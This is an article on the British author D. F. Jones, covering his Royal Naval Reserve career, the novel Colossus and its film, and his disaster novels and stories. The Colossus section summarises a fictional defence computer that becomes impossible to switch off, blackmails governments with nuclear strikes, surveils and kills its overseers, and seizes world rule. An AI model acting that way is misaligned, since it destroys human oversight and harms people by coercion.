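# D. F. Jones: Royal Navy Reserve Officer and Author of Colossus

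## Naval service and what is known of his life

Dennis Feltham Jones (1918–1981), who published as D. F. Jones, was a British science fiction writer and an officer in the Royal Navy's reserve. Readers remember him for his first novel, *Colossus* (1966), and its film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In the novel, a defence computer uses its control of American nuclear weapons to rule mankind. Jones wrote seven more novels and three short stories.

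Jones's life is far less well documented than his books. One official notice from 1969 records his rank, his branch of the service and two honours. Nearly everything else comes from a few lines about him from magazines, publishers and websites, often in almost the same words.

Sources disagree on Jones's year of birth and place of death. LibraryThing's *D. F. Jones*, an entry on a site where readers catalogue their books, lists his birth in London on 15 July 1918 and his death there on 1 April 1981. SFF Chronicles' *Dennis Feltham Jones*, a page on a science fiction forum, gives the same dates and birthplace but places his death in Cornwall. A publisher's blurb on the e-book site ManyBooks describes him as living in Cornwall "until his death in 1981", which suggests he died there but doesn't rule out London. Hachette's *D. F. Jones*, a bookseller's author page, gives his birth year as 1917.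 None of the four cites a birth or death certificate. The July 1918 date is probably the better one, if only because it is more specific, but these pages name no document that supports it.

### The 1969 honour

The firm evidence of Jones's naval service is in The London Gazette (1969), the British government's official journal. Its supplement of 14 June 1969, which carried the honours for the Queen's official birthday, lists "Commander Dennis Feltham JONES, V.R.D., Royal Naval Reserve" among the navy's new Officers of the Order of the British Empire (OBE), in the order's military division.

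Jones was a commander in the navy, a rank above lieutenant commander and below captain. This rank is separate from the grade of Commander (CBE) in the Order of the British Empire. Jones was an Officer of the order (OBE), one grade below Commander.

The Royal Naval Reserve (RNR) is the navy's volunteer reserve, whose members train alongside their ordinary work and go on active service in wartime. The original RNR, created in 1859, recruited men who worked on merchant ships. The Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve (RNVR), created in 1903, took civilians from any trade. The two merged in 1958 to form the present RNR, according to *Royal Naval Reserve* (2019), an online history of the force. The letters RNR after an officer's name in 1969 therefore do not show which of the two the officer had originally joined.

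The VRD was the long-service decoration for officers on the volunteer side of the reserve, while officers of the old RNR had a separate one. Jones therefore very probably entered the navy as a civilian volunteer, without a previous career in the merchant fleet. The VRD required twenty years of service, with years of war service counted double. If Jones took a commission in September 1939 and served throughout the war, he would have had twelve years' credit by September 1945 and needed another eight, reaching the total in 1953. Even if he had joined at eighteen, in 1936, he would not have reached it until about 1950, and if he joined after September 1939, the date would be later than 1953. On any of these assumptions, he stayed in the reserve for years after most wartime volunteers had left.

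He also seems to have still been serving when he received the OBE. The Gazette put "(Retired)" after the names of officers who had left, including three other commanders on the same list, but not after his. He was fifty, and *Colossus* had been in print for three years, so he would have been a reserve officer for at least part of his time as a novelist.

The entry lists no ship, wartime rank or posting, and doesn't mention his novels. It also gives no reason for the honour, although two of the lieutenant commanders who received the junior grade (MBE) have brief notes in brackets about work with the forces of Ghana and Malaysia. Of the fourteen people on the navy's OBE list, twelve were commanders in one branch or another, while the CBEs went to captains and commodores and most of the MBEs to lieutenant commanders. An OBE was therefore roughly what a commander chosen for an honour could expect.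 Jones was the only reservist among the fourteen, and there was also exactly one reservist among the naval CBEs and one among the naval MBEs, which suggests that a place was kept for the reserve at each level. All this points to an award for long and useful work in the reserve. It is much less likely that he was being rewarded for something he did in the war, which had ended twenty-four years earlier.

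The letters after his name allow one more inference. The Gazette printed the decorations that its officers already held: the officer directly above him, Commander Arthur Charles Wilson Jones, has the Distinguished Service Cross, a medal for gallantry at sea. Dennis Jones has only the VRD. Whatever he did between 1939 and 1945, it apparently did not bring him a gallantry award of the kind that carries letters. (A mention in despatches, the lesser form of recognition, carries none, so he may have had one of those.)

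Two Commander Joneses also appear in consecutive lines, so surname and rank alone are not enough to identify the novelist. In January 1969, five months before the honour, The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1969), an American monthly, printed his short story "Black Snowstorm" with an editor's note that calls him "Commander D. F. Jones". The initials, rank and date all fit this officer. The biographical pages on the novelist expand the initials to Dennis Feltham, and Feltham is a rare middle name. No single document from the period gives the full name, the reserve service and the novels together, but a second Commander D. F. Jones writing science fiction in 1969 would be a remarkable coincidence.

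### The wartime rank

Most short biographies go further and describe Jones as a Royal Navy commander during the Second World War. The earliest known printing of this claim is in the same magazine, a year and a half later. In its introduction to "The Tocsin", a story about sunken warships off the Cornish coast, The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1970) stated that Jones "was a commander in the British Navy throughout World War II" and gave this as the explanation for the story's authentic naval background.

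Taken literally, it cannot be right. Jones was twenty-one when Britain entered the war and twenty-seven when it ended. (With Hachette's birth year he was at most a year older.) Officers of that age were sub-lieutenants and lieutenants. The website *Royal Navy (RN) Officers 1939-1945* has compiled careers from official sources, and its entries show how long the climb took even for full-time professionals who had entered the navy as boys:

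| Officer | Born | Lieutenant | Lieutenant commander | Commander | Age at promotion to commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P. H. G. James | 1896 | Nov 1917 | Nov 1925 | Dec 1931 | 35 |
| U. H. R. James | 1902 | Aug 1923 | Aug 1931 | Dec 1938 | 36 |
| J. de F. Jago | 1908 | Oct 1930 | Oct 1938 | June 1945 | 37 |
| C. A. James | 1916 | May 1939 | May 1947 | Dec 1949 | 33 |

All four men became lieutenant commanders exactly eight years after becoming lieutenants, a promotion based on time served. The next promotion depended on selection, and they waited another two and a half to seven years for it.

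Christopher James, the last in the table, is the best comparison because he was less than two years older than Jones. He became a midshipman at seventeen, and by the summer of 1941 he had commanded two motor torpedo boats, led a flotilla of them and earned a mention in despatches. When the war ended he was still an acting lieutenant commander, a temporary rank he had held since November 1944, and he did not become a commander until four years later. A volunteer with less training and a later start is unlikely to have been promoted past him. The careers of reserve officers support the same conclusion. Thomas Easton, six years older than Jones, joined the RNVR in 1934, became an acting lieutenant commander in about 1944 and did not receive the full rank until 1946.

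The cases in the table make it improbable that a volunteer of twenty-seven was a commander, but they are too few to rule it out, and there were unusual promotions in wartime. The claim therefore needs a document to support it, and nobody who repeats it cites one. If Jones had risen at the same pace as the men in the table, he would have become a commander between about 1951 and 1955, though it may well have taken longer in the reserve. The record shows only that he held the rank by January 1969.

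The magazine's staff already knew Jones as Commander Jones in 1969. If they then learned that he had served in the war, an editor writing a three-sentence introduction might easily have combined the two facts and given him his later rank a quarter of a century early. This is a guess, but it explains the mistake without assuming that anyone made anything up, and the more likely part of the sentence, that Jones was in the navy during the war, could still be true.

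Later versions have blurred the claim further. The Hachette page describes Jones as "a naval commander during World War II", with a small c, which could be read as meaning that he commanded a vessel. The 1970 note, where the phrase seems to start, was about rank, and there is no evidence that Jones commanded a vessel of any size. It would have been quite possible for a junior officer to do so. Christopher James had his first boat at twenty-three, and volunteers commanded small vessels too. *Lieutenant-Commander Geoffrey Holder-Jones DSM VRD RNVR*, an obituary in The Naval Review, describes a man three years older than Jones who captained an armed trawler.

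Better evidence of Jones's service ought to exist. During the war the Admiralty regularly issued a directory of its officers. *The Navy List* (1944), the edition for February of that year, has an alphabetical index of RNVR officers about four hundred pages long, as well as lists by seniority and by ship. An entry for Jones in any wartime edition would give his true rank at that date and perhaps his ship. None of the biographical notes cites such an entry, or any notice in the Gazette of his first commission, his promotions or his VRD.

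A personal service record would be better still. The National Archives' guide *Royal Naval Reserve officers' service records 1862-1964* describes one series of these, in which an officer's file can include his date and place of birth, promotions, training, home address, and ships, with the dates he joined and left each. Such a record would settle most of the open questions about Jones, including his year of birth. However, the series covers the RNR and notes its officers' merchant service, so the papers of an officer who joined through the RNVR may be elsewhere.

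### Cornwall and civilian work

Jones's residence in Cornwall is better supported than his wartime rank. The 1970 note in The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction describes him as living there at a time when he was selling stories to the magazine, and an editor would normally get such a detail from the author or his agent. "The Tocsin" itself opens with an aside on Cornish legend and refers curious readers to the files of a newspaper in Truro, the county town, which is at least consistent with a local author. The later biographies all repeat that he lived in Cornwall but omit the town or village, when he moved there and why.

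There is no record of Jones's civilian work in the magazine notes or on the publishers' pages. Reserve service was part-time in peacetime, so he must have had another source of income in the twenty years between the end of the war and *Colossus*. His rank and decoration do not indicate what it was, because the volunteer reserve took people from many occupations. Holder-Jones, a captain who also held the VRD, painted Brighton Pier after demobilisation, then trained as a teacher and ended his career as headmaster of a church school in Hove. No evidence connects Jones with computing, engineering or any other technical trade, despite the subject of his first novel. No obituary of him has surfaced, nor any interview in which he discusses his working life or explains why he began to publish fiction in his late forties.

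## Colossus (1966), the novel that began his career

The London firm Rupert Hart-Davis published *Colossus* in 1966. The novel is a Cold War thriller in which politicians and scientists give a computer most of its power through a series of decisions that look sensible at the time, and discover too late that they cannot reverse any of them.

The story takes place in the United States of North America (USNA), a superpower, in the 1990s or very soon after. In the opening chapter the President tells Charles Forbin, a scientist in his early fifties, that Truman was in office when Forbin was in nappies, and Truman left the White House in 1953. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, dates the trilogy to the late twenty-second century, which cannot be right for this book.

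### How the machine takes control

After twelve years on Project Colossus, a computer that will control the country's nuclear weapons, Forbin arrives at the White House to report that it is ready. In this first scene, which BingeBooks reprints, the President mainly wants relief from his responsibility. He recalls Truman's desk sign about where the buck stops and says that Colossus will take over "the big buck of a mega-million lives" that every President since Roosevelt has carried. He also expects the machine to settle the Cold War. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, a review by Mark Yon, adds the official arguments that a computer can weigh more information than any human staff, that it cannot lose its temper, and that the country can spend less on its armed forces.

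The President immediately dictates the order to activate Colossus. In doing so he gives up his power to launch nuclear weapons and, more seriously as it turns out, his power to withhold them.

The machine lies inside the Rocky Mountains, and once it is running nobody can reach it, alter it or switch it off. This is meant to preserve deterrence. If an enemy could sabotage Colossus, or frighten a President into holding it back, the threat of retaliation would lose its force, and an off switch would be the obvious target. Yon thinks modern builders would insist on safeguards. The novel leaves them out because they would make Colossus vulnerable, a reason Yon finds "plausible, but not great". It is a good argument about deterrence, but the designers mistakenly consider only enemies outside the project, and a barrier that stops a Soviet saboteur will also stop Forbin. Yon quotes the official assurance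 that Colossus "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat", but this leaves the machine to judge what counts as a threat.

Forbin partly sees this, but late and vaguely. He feels, "more by instinct than anything I can prove", that the machine will have large side effects. He compares it to a new kind of insecticide that killed the natural enemies of the red mite and left the mites to overrun parts of the Midwest. The government could withdraw the insecticide, but with Colossus "there is no way of walking back". The President replies that they can tackle lesser problems as they crop up, as governments normally do, but the machine's design rules this out.

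Forbin asks again whether the President is sure, but he doesn't refuse to go on. He tells the President that this is "one buck that I have now passed to you", and by the end of the scene the President has passed the responsibility on to the machine. Dellinger recounts a related exchange in which a worried colleague says that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin answers that non-scientists should have to read it.

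Before the activation, Forbin's team also lets Colossus run its own final check. The builders have tested it repeatedly, but someone suggests that the machine could do the final check better than they could, and two groups of experts agree. Colossus examines itself for three days and nights and, about an hour before Forbin sees the President, reports that it is satisfied. From then on the humans have no independent way of knowing whether the machine is sound, because they have accepted its own report as the best evidence.

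The first surprise after Colossus is activated is the discovery of Guardian, a Soviet defence computer of the same kind. Yon writes that Colossus itself reports Guardian's existence, while Dellinger writes that the news comes from the Soviet side. Either way, the Americans lose the advantage they thought they had gained. Both machines are sealed, and each government can appeal only to its own.

Colossus then asks to communicate with Guardian. The request alarms Forbin, who did not build Colossus to be able to ask for things. Colossus is also working far faster than he had predicted. But he agrees, because contact with the other side's system seems to fit the task of defending the country, and both governments give permission. The machines begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories beyond human knowledge, too quickly for either side to follow, so the humans can no longer tell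 what their own defence system is saying to the enemy's. They could have refused the link, but they still took Colossus for a tool with a fixed purpose, even though its request was evidence against that.

The President and the Soviet leader now fear for their military secrets and cut the connection, the one part of the system humans still control. Colossus and Guardian demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and both machines refuse to intercept them until the connection is restored. The leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people. The President's aide, Prytzkammer, dies of fright during the crisis.

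This is the turning point of the novel. The missiles work as blackmail only because the activation order took away the President's power to stand the weapons down. If he still had that power, he could have cut the link at no risk. After the strikes, the governments still exist but follow the machines' instructions. The machines tap the hotline between Washington and Moscow and aim both arsenals at the rest of the world. Soviet agents kill Guardian's creator, Academician Kupri, on Guardian's orders.

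Before his death, Kupri had agreed with Forbin on a plan to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, which the machines depend on humans to do. But Colossus watches and listens to Forbin constantly, whereas in the opening chapter the President could get some privacy by telling an aide to switch off a monitor. Forbin invents a love affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, and tells Colossus that humans need regular sex, a subject it does not understand. Colossus allows her private visits, and she carries messages to the others.

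All the sabotage fails. Colossus detects the tampering at one American silo, explodes the warhead there and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. It executes the saboteurs it catches. The humans can no longer resist in secret, because they accepted surveillance to avoid further strikes.

Under the final terms, Colossus will govern the world, with Forbin as its spokesman. Forbin must build an even more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose inhabitants have to leave. After the destruction of Los Angeles, he asks Colossus to kill him. Colossus instead predicts that he will come "to respect and love me", as other people will. Forbin answers "Never!", and the novel ends with the word "Never?"

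### Two American editions and a film

Putnam published the American hardcover on 12 January 1967, with the subtitle *A Novel of Tomorrow That Could Happen Today*. Kirkus Reviews (1967), an American journal that reviews books before publication, covered it in its 1 January issue. The reviewer called the novel's impact "stunning", described the plot as man "hoist again by his own scientific petard" and welcomed a first novelist "who handles his material with precision and assurance". In Britain, Alastair Bevan wrote in the February issue of the magazine *SF Impulse* that the theme was familiar but that Jones's treatment made the book compulsively readable.

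Author Wars' *Colossus*, an online bibliography entry, lists the hardcover at $4.95 and a Berkley Medallion paperback, published in October, at sixty cents. The novel was therefore on sale in America at about an eighth of its original price within ten months. Jones's second novel also appeared in 1967, and Universal later filmed *Colossus*.

That was a strong start for an unknown writer. No sales figures or contracts have come to light, so it is unclear how well the book did financially. Savino (2023), in *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, calls the book a bestseller without citing figures and wrongly calls the film a hit.

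Joseph Sargent directed the film from a script by James Bridges. Eric Braeden plays Forbin, Susan Clark plays Markham and Gordon Pinsent plays the President. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* dates the film to 1969, which may reflect when Universal made it. It premiered in New York on 4 April 1970 and opened to the public there in early May as *The Forbin Project*, taking $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, then released it again in Los Angeles in August as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. By October it had taken about $309,000 at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, against a budget of $2 million.

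Critics were kinder to the film. Vincent Canby praised its humour and intelligence in *The New York Times*, and in 1971 it received a Hugo nomination for best dramatic presentation. The Hugos, the main awards voted on by science fiction fans, normally go to work from the previous year, so the nomination also supports a 1970 release date.

CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), an article by Keith Roysdon, calls the film a faithful adaptation. That is fair for the outline, but several of the changes affect the meaning:

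| | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| The President | Short, stout and red-faced | Resembles John F. Kennedy |
| Strikes after the link is cut | The computers destroy both missiles, but thousands die | Colossus stops the Soviet missile; the American one destroys a Soviet oil field and a town |
| Punishment for the sabotage | Los Angeles | Two warheads explode in their silos, one in each country |
| Site of the new computer | Isle of Wight | Crete |
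| Last word | "Never?" | "Never!" |

The last change matters most. Bridges and Sargent end with Forbin defiant, while Jones leaves open whether the machine's prediction is already coming true. Yon also notes that the novel gives more access to Forbin's feelings and discusses sex openly, while the film only hints at it.

Interest in the story continued despite the film's poor box office. Canadian radio broadcast a dramatisation in 1972, with Barry Morse as the voice of Colossus. Universal later developed a remake with the director Ron Howard, and in 2010 Will Smith was to star, but it was never made. The novel was out of print in Britain for many years until Venture Press issued an electronic edition in 2015.

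### The name and the wartime Colossus

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used electronic computers called Colossus against German ciphers. Jones, a naval officer, later gave the same name to the giant defence computer in his novel, so he may have heard something about them.

Jones cannot have read about the wartime Colossus before writing his novel, which came out four years before the first hint of the machine in print. Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine* describes computer scientist Brian Randell's search for evidence of it. The earliest public trace that Randell found was a 1970 article by Jack Good, a Bletchley Park mathematician, which mentions a British codebreaking machine but doesn't name it. Another veteran, Donald Michie, told Randell the name, and in 1972 Randell published what he had learned. The government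 released nothing official until 1975, when, according to Times Higher Education, it issued photographs and a one-page description. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) also describes the first official information as a single page and a few pictures.

The remaining possibility is that Jones knew the name privately. This is not impossible, because the navy was closely involved at Bletchley Park and members of its women's service operated the Colossus machines. But there is no evidence that Jones was ever there or knew anyone who worked there. If he did know the name, he took a strange risk by naming a novel after a machine that was still a well-kept secret, since he was probably still a reserve officer at the time.

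Coincidence is the easier explanation. "Colossus" is an ordinary word for something gigantic, and any educated reader would have known of the Colossus of Rhodes. Universal reportedly dropped the word from the film's first title because it might remind audiences of Steve Reeves's Hercules films. The Royal Navy had also used the name, most recently for an aircraft carrier that entered service near the end of the war. A naval officer was far more likely to have heard of the ship than of the computer, though nothing shows that Jones had either in mind.

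Jones is not known to have commented on the name, his sources for the novel, or computers. Forbin's warnings are those of a character and may not reflect Jones's own views. The insecticide story recalls Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a famous attack on pesticides published four years before the novel, but it is not known whether Jones had read it.

### Human folly and machine rule

*SF Encyclopedia* calls the film's subtext "the usual one": it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. The ending supports this reading. Colossus offers an end to war and has the means to deliver it, but Forbin answers "Never!" His refusal would be mere stubbornness if peace were all that mattered, yet the audience is plainly meant to take his side.

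But the plot never presents the choice so clearly. Colossus's rule is not peaceful, at least while it is being established, and the people of Los Angeles die under it. The characters also do not choose between folly and surrender, because surrendering is their greatest folly. The President gives up control out of weariness and vanity, in a brief meeting. The encyclopedia's reading also suits the film better than the novel, which ends with a question mark that makes Forbin's preference for freedom look less secure.

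Roysdon, writing in December 2026, takes the film as a warning about AI and connects it with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Roysdon's favourite detail is a boy in a crowd who wears a T-shirt with the Colossus logo as the machine prepares to announce its rule. Roysdon points out that somebody is making these shirts and people are buying them.

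This interpretation draws on the part of the story before anyone has to choose between peace and freedom, when the builders go ahead, the machine turns out to be more capable than they intended, and the public celebrates. The novel supports this interpretation better than the shirt does. In the first chapter, Forbin compares the project to the race to the moon, when "we were all in such a hurry to get there first" that nobody considered what it was for. Coxon makes a very similar complaint about the AI companies.

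The comparison has limits, though. Colossus can rule the world because two governments deliberately gave their computers nuclear weapons and made it impossible to take them back. Its greater intelligence helps it find Guardian and catch saboteurs, but without the missiles it could not force anyone to restore the link. The novel is a more precise warning about irreversibly delegating power than about a machine that has to acquire power itself, although it does show that a system can develop aims its designers never gave it.

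The novel was not an especially early treatment of artificial intelligence. Roysdon traces the theme in cinema back to *Metropolis* in 1927, Bevan already thought it familiar in 1967, and *SF Encyclopedia* describes Colossus as an AI "of the old school". Savino, however, applies the warning to the novel itself and calls it one of the earliest treatments of the subject.

The novel was ahead of events in one respect, since Jones made a link between two computers central to its plot in 1966, three years before the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, carried a message. *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, a page on a University of Southern California website, links the film to anxiety about computer networks because it reached cinemas a few months after the ARPANET's first connection. That may explain how audiences in 1970 felt about the film, but not where the idea came from, since Jones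 had already used it in the novel.

Another recent comparison fits only the film. *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970*, an October 2026 blog post from Thanks for that, Jim, describes Forbin as a smug "tech bro" who talks an easily led President into giving an AI control of the country's defences. The description has some basis in the film, which opens with Forbin personally switching on the machine. In the novel, the President is the eager one, and Forbin is at fault because he voices his doubts only when the machine is finished and then helps to start it anyway.

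## Implosion, Denver Is Missing and other stories of disaster, 1967–1975

Jones wrote two disaster novels before returning to Colossus in 1974. Most well-known disaster novels are British. SF Encyclopedia's *Disaster* traces the British tradition from H. G. Wells in the 1890s to John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), where nearly everyone goes blind, and John Christopher's *The Death of Grass* (1956), where a virus kills the crops. It lists Jones's 1971 novel among their many successors and mentions a suggestion that the British taste for such stories was related to the country's decline as a world power.

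Some of these books belong to a gentler type that Brian Aldiss named the "cosy catastrophe". In the formula that Walton (2009) describes in *Who reads cosy catastrophes?*, most people die quickly, and the middle-class heroes survive and start building a better world in the empty cities. By Walton's definition, the heroes of a true disaster novel have a horrible time too. Jones's stories are closer to true disaster novels. They also differ from Wyndham's, where the government disappears almost overnight, because the authorities usually survive and much of the plot concerns what they do next.

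### Implosion

Rupert Hart-Davis published *Implosion* in 1967 at thirty shillings, and Putnam published the American edition in May 1968. Author Wars also lists a book-club edition and paperbacks from Berkley and Panther.

Sales's (2012) review, in *A British SF Masterwork*, gives the fullest account of the plot. A small, unnamed Eastern Bloc country develops Prolix, a drug that stops women ovulating. Its premier, the illegitimate son of a British diplomat, chooses Britain as the target. The drug goes into the water supply in autumn 1971, and within two years most British women are sterile.

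Reviewers disagree about what share of women are infertile. Sales gives 80%, Kirkus Reviews (1968) gives 85%, and a book blog, Mt. Benson Report's *07.01 Implosion by D.F Jones* (2007), gives 95%. The figure determines how much the state must demand of the women who can still conceive. A population holds steady at an average of about 2.1 children per woman. If 20% of women are fertile, each of them needs ten or eleven children to maintain that average. If 15% are fertile, each needs fourteen, and if 5% are fertile, each needs forty-two.

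The Kirkus figure fits the story well, since Julia Bart, the main female character, has eighteen children in five years. She could hardly have more than six pregnancies in that time, so she would have to carry triplets on average. According to Hachette UK's description of *Implosion*, doctors use hormone treatment and artificial insemination to produce triplets, quadruplets and quintuplets, and the women continue until "they die of exhaustion".

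In Sales's summary, Britain's population is heading for about five million by the mid-1980s. That number must be wrong, though the mistake could be Jones's or the reviewer's. Britain had some 56 million people in 1971 and about 650,000 deaths a year, so even with no births it would have lost fewer than ten million by the mid-1980s. A fall *of* five million would be about right.

Voters respond to the crisis by electing a government with sweeping powers. John Bart, a doctor and Julia's husband, becomes Minister for Health and Regeneration. His ministry sends every fertile woman to a breeding camp and puts the children in National Schools, which educate them well and keep them away from dangers such as traffic. The government demolishes villages and abandons towns when too few people are left to sustain them.

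Aldiss had already written about a sterile world in *Greybeard* (1964), but everyone there is sterile, so a state has no fertile women to conscript. Some women remain fertile in *Implosion*, and Jones writes more about their conscription than about extinction.

A British decision spreads the harm abroad. After a raid on the enemy laboratory, British scientists copy the drug but cannot find a cure, and the government publishes the formula. This is defensible, since more laboratories could then look for an antidote. But the formula also gives other countries a cheap weapon, and they soon suffer the same harm. Inventaire's *Implosion*, a catalogue entry, describes them using Prolix on each other.

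Julia enters the camp as one of the scheme's keenest supporters, after heavy government propaganda. She changes her mind as the regime inside grows brutal. The staff whip women for offences as minor as smoking, even women who are not pregnant. She escapes, discovers that the country outside is nothing like what she heard in the camp, and finds Bart living with her sterile identical twin. The sisters turn on each other, and Julia returns to the camp. Sales hints at a final twist, caused by nature, but does not reveal it.

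Julia has the best right of any character to object to the camps, and she does, but she loses. Her defeat and the whippings suggest that Jones meant readers to be horrified. Her sister keeps her freedom and gets the husband precisely because she is of no use to the state, which is a bleak comment on the value the country puts on fertile women. Yet the novel treats Bart, the minister who built the system, leniently. He is, in Sales's words, "young and noble and brilliant at organisation", and Julia's final defeat results from a quarrel between two women over him.

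Critics have said little about this. The Kirkus reviewer objected to the writing more than to the camps, found the book "dry as a demographic report" and concluded that "the conception is boundless, but the writer is limited". Mt. Benson Report's reviewer picked the book up because it sounded like *Children of Men*, P. D. James's later novel about a world without births. The reviewer enjoyed the problem of how to run a shrinking country but found the marriage plot "really dated", and mentioned Julia's doubts about treating women like cattle as a turn in the story without judging how well Jones handles them.

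Sales is the harshest reviewer and concentrates on class. The Barts are the "right sort", Jones treats the few working-class characters with patronising indulgence, and the politics are simplistic. Sales rejects the label "cosy", partly because the characters drink more brandy than tea, and proposes "Mayfair catastrophe". Sales also notes that this future Britain still uses pounds, shillings and pence. The government had announced in 1966 that Britain would switch to decimal currency in February 1971, several months before the attack in the novel, so Jones either missed the news or ignored it.

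### Denver Is Missing

Walker published *Denver Is Missing* in New York in 1971. According to Author Wars, the British edition, *Don't Pick the Flowers*, came later, but the British title is older. In June 1970 *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* announced *Don't Pick the Flowers* as forthcoming from Walker, which presumably changed the title before publication.

The title *Denver Is Missing* fits the book poorly. The blog Schlock Value's review points out that Denver suffers but does not go missing, and that none of the main action takes place there. The original title probably refers to a point late in the book when the authorities urge people not to kill plants or even walk on the grass, because plants make oxygen.

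The disaster begins with a research project to drill deep into the Pacific seabed, where Mitch, the narrator, works as a geologist. The project resembles Project Mohole, a real American attempt that ended in 1966. The drill breaks into a huge pocket of gas, and the sea begins to bubble. Everyone expects the gas to run out soon. Mitch goes to study it aboard a US Navy destroyer, whose crew nearly suffocates. The gas is pure nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. It is not poisonous, but it does harm by displacing oxygen.

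Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen. Mixed with an equal amount of added nitrogen, it would be about 10.5% oxygen. At sea level, that mixture supplies roughly as much oxygen as the air at 5,500 metres, where the pressure is half as high. Climbers can adapt to that height over several weeks, but people suddenly exposed to it would become weak and confused, and many of the old and sick would die. In Denver, at 1,600 metres, the same mixture would be like the air at nearly 7,000 metres, so Jones is right to make the high cities fail first. Most fuels also stop burning at 10.5% oxygen, so a sailing boat would be a better means of escape than a car.

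In the novel the cloud crosses the United States and heads for Europe. A suffocating cloud near the leak is plausible, because the nitrogen would push the ordinary air aside, but farther away the wind would mix the two. Covering the mainland United States with an equal mix of nitrogen and ordinary air, from the ground to the top of the atmosphere, would take about 40 trillion tonnes of nitrogen, and the leak would have to replace it every few days as the weather carried it off. Spread around the globe, that much nitrogen would lower the oxygen share of the air only from 21% to about 20.8%, which nobody would notice.

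A leak large enough to halve oxygen's share of the air worldwide would have to double the amount of gas in the atmosphere. Even then people would not suffocate, because all the oxygen would still be there. Air pressure at sea level would double, so each breath would contain about as much oxygen as before. Jones's premise can work for the region around the leak, and perhaps some way downwind, but not for the whole world.

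The source of the gas is harder to accept. The Earth's mantle contains a great deal of nitrogen, but it is bound in minerals, and rock at that depth could not keep open a large enough cavity. Sparing the grass would not help much either, because the oxygen that all the plants and algae on Earth produce in a year is well under a thousandth of the amount already in the air.

The American government at first keeps the leak secret and only closes the shipping lanes around it. Then people in the high country begin to fall ill. Bette, a doctor Mitch is courting, goes to help in Denver, which is under martial law, and comes back badly shaken. She and Mitch leave California with Bill, a British yachtsman, and his girlfriend Karen on Bill's yacht, the *Mayfly*.

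They find Hawaii crammed with refugees. An earthquake near the drill hole may have sealed it, but the quake sends enormous waves across the Pacific. Mitch uses his knowledge of geology to choose an island that will shelter the yacht, and the four of them survive there while the waves devastate Japan and much of California falls into the sea. Later they rescue Sandra, a selfish eighteen-year-old who wastes their water and sets them against one another.

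At the naval base at Pago Pago, Mitch wrongly concludes that Bette and Bill are lovers and flies home to help. He finds California in ruins, the dollar worthless and soldiers under orders to shoot anyone who tries to steal oxygen. Bette follows him, and they reconcile. Nobody has found a way to clean the air.

Schlock Value's reviewer had hated another of Jones's novels but was surprised to enjoy this one as "a soap opera with a disaster backdrop", and liked that mankind gets no last-minute rescue. The reviewer's main complaint is that Mitch describes nearly every woman by her hair colour and the size of her breasts, though the reviewer partly excuses this as a trait of the narrator. Hachette New Zealand's modern description of *Don't Pick the Flowers* weakens that excuse, since it still calls the crew "two men and two girls", although one of the women is a doctor.

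The reviewer also faults Mitch for treating continental drift as an unproved theory, claiming that geologists had widely accepted plate tectonics since 1958. Most geologists accepted it only in the late 1960s, so Jones was at most a few years behind. Jones's knowledge of the sea impressed the reviewer much more. Bill's talk of atolls, the doldrums and how to ride out a tidal wave could, the reviewer wrote, serve as "a crash-course in dealing with the ocean".

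### Two magazine stories: "Coffee Break" and "Black Snowstorm"

All three of Jones's short stories first appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Little is recorded about the earliest, "Coffee Break" (October 1968). Author Wars' *Coffee Break* shows that it was later reprinted in *Laughing Space*, an anthology of humorous science fiction, so it was presumably comic.

"Black Snowstorm" followed in January 1969. In the story, a swarm of locusts destroys much of Rome, and nobody has done anything to cause it. Its introduction in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* contrasted disasters "of commission", such as nuclear war, with disasters "of omission", and put the story in the second group. *Implosion* belongs in the first group.

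Locust control has been neglected for years because the countries that suffer from locusts cannot afford it, richer countries are unaffected, and a long quiet spell has made everyone careless. Heavy desert rain and warm, damp winds then produce a swarm in Arabia and carry it west. Jones works out its size in the dialogue, and his arithmetic is correct. Half a million locusts weigh a ton, a square mile can hold 200 million of them, and a swarm can cover 200 square miles, which makes 40 billion insects weighing 80,000 tons. Each eats its own weight in a day.

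Much of what follows concerns messages that arrive too late. Georges Kalb, a Lebanese businessman and amateur entomologist, drives through ten miles of locusts near Beirut and recognises the species. His host tries to ring the chief of police, but the telephone is dead, probably because the insects have brought down the line. The crew of a freighter do not mention the swarm until they dock. A report from a cruise liner eventually reaches the World Health Organization in Rome, whose staff have no contact with the weather forecasters and so do not know that a cold front is about to force the insects down. (Jones seems to have confused two agencies. The United Nations body in Rome that deals with locusts is the Food and Agriculture Organization.)

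The first effective response comes from an American airstrip near Naples, where a radar operator mistakes the swarm for a flock of birds. A captain turns away an incoming transport plane, seals the buildings and sends out a warning. The warning reaches Rome's international airport in time to stop all flying, but not the control tower at Ciampino, the city's other airport. A business jet flies into the swarm, which chokes its engines, and crashes into the tower. An airliner with 149 passengers, left without guidance from the ground, comes down on the main railway station.

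Cars skid on crushed insects, a petrol tanker sets a street on fire, and hundreds of people die in stampedes. By dawn the cold rain has subdued the swarm. Luigi, a café owner, survives after locking his staff and customers out of the kitchen. A skidding car kills Maria, a shopgirl, and the policeman she had hoped to meet, and the reader learns in the last line that he was married.

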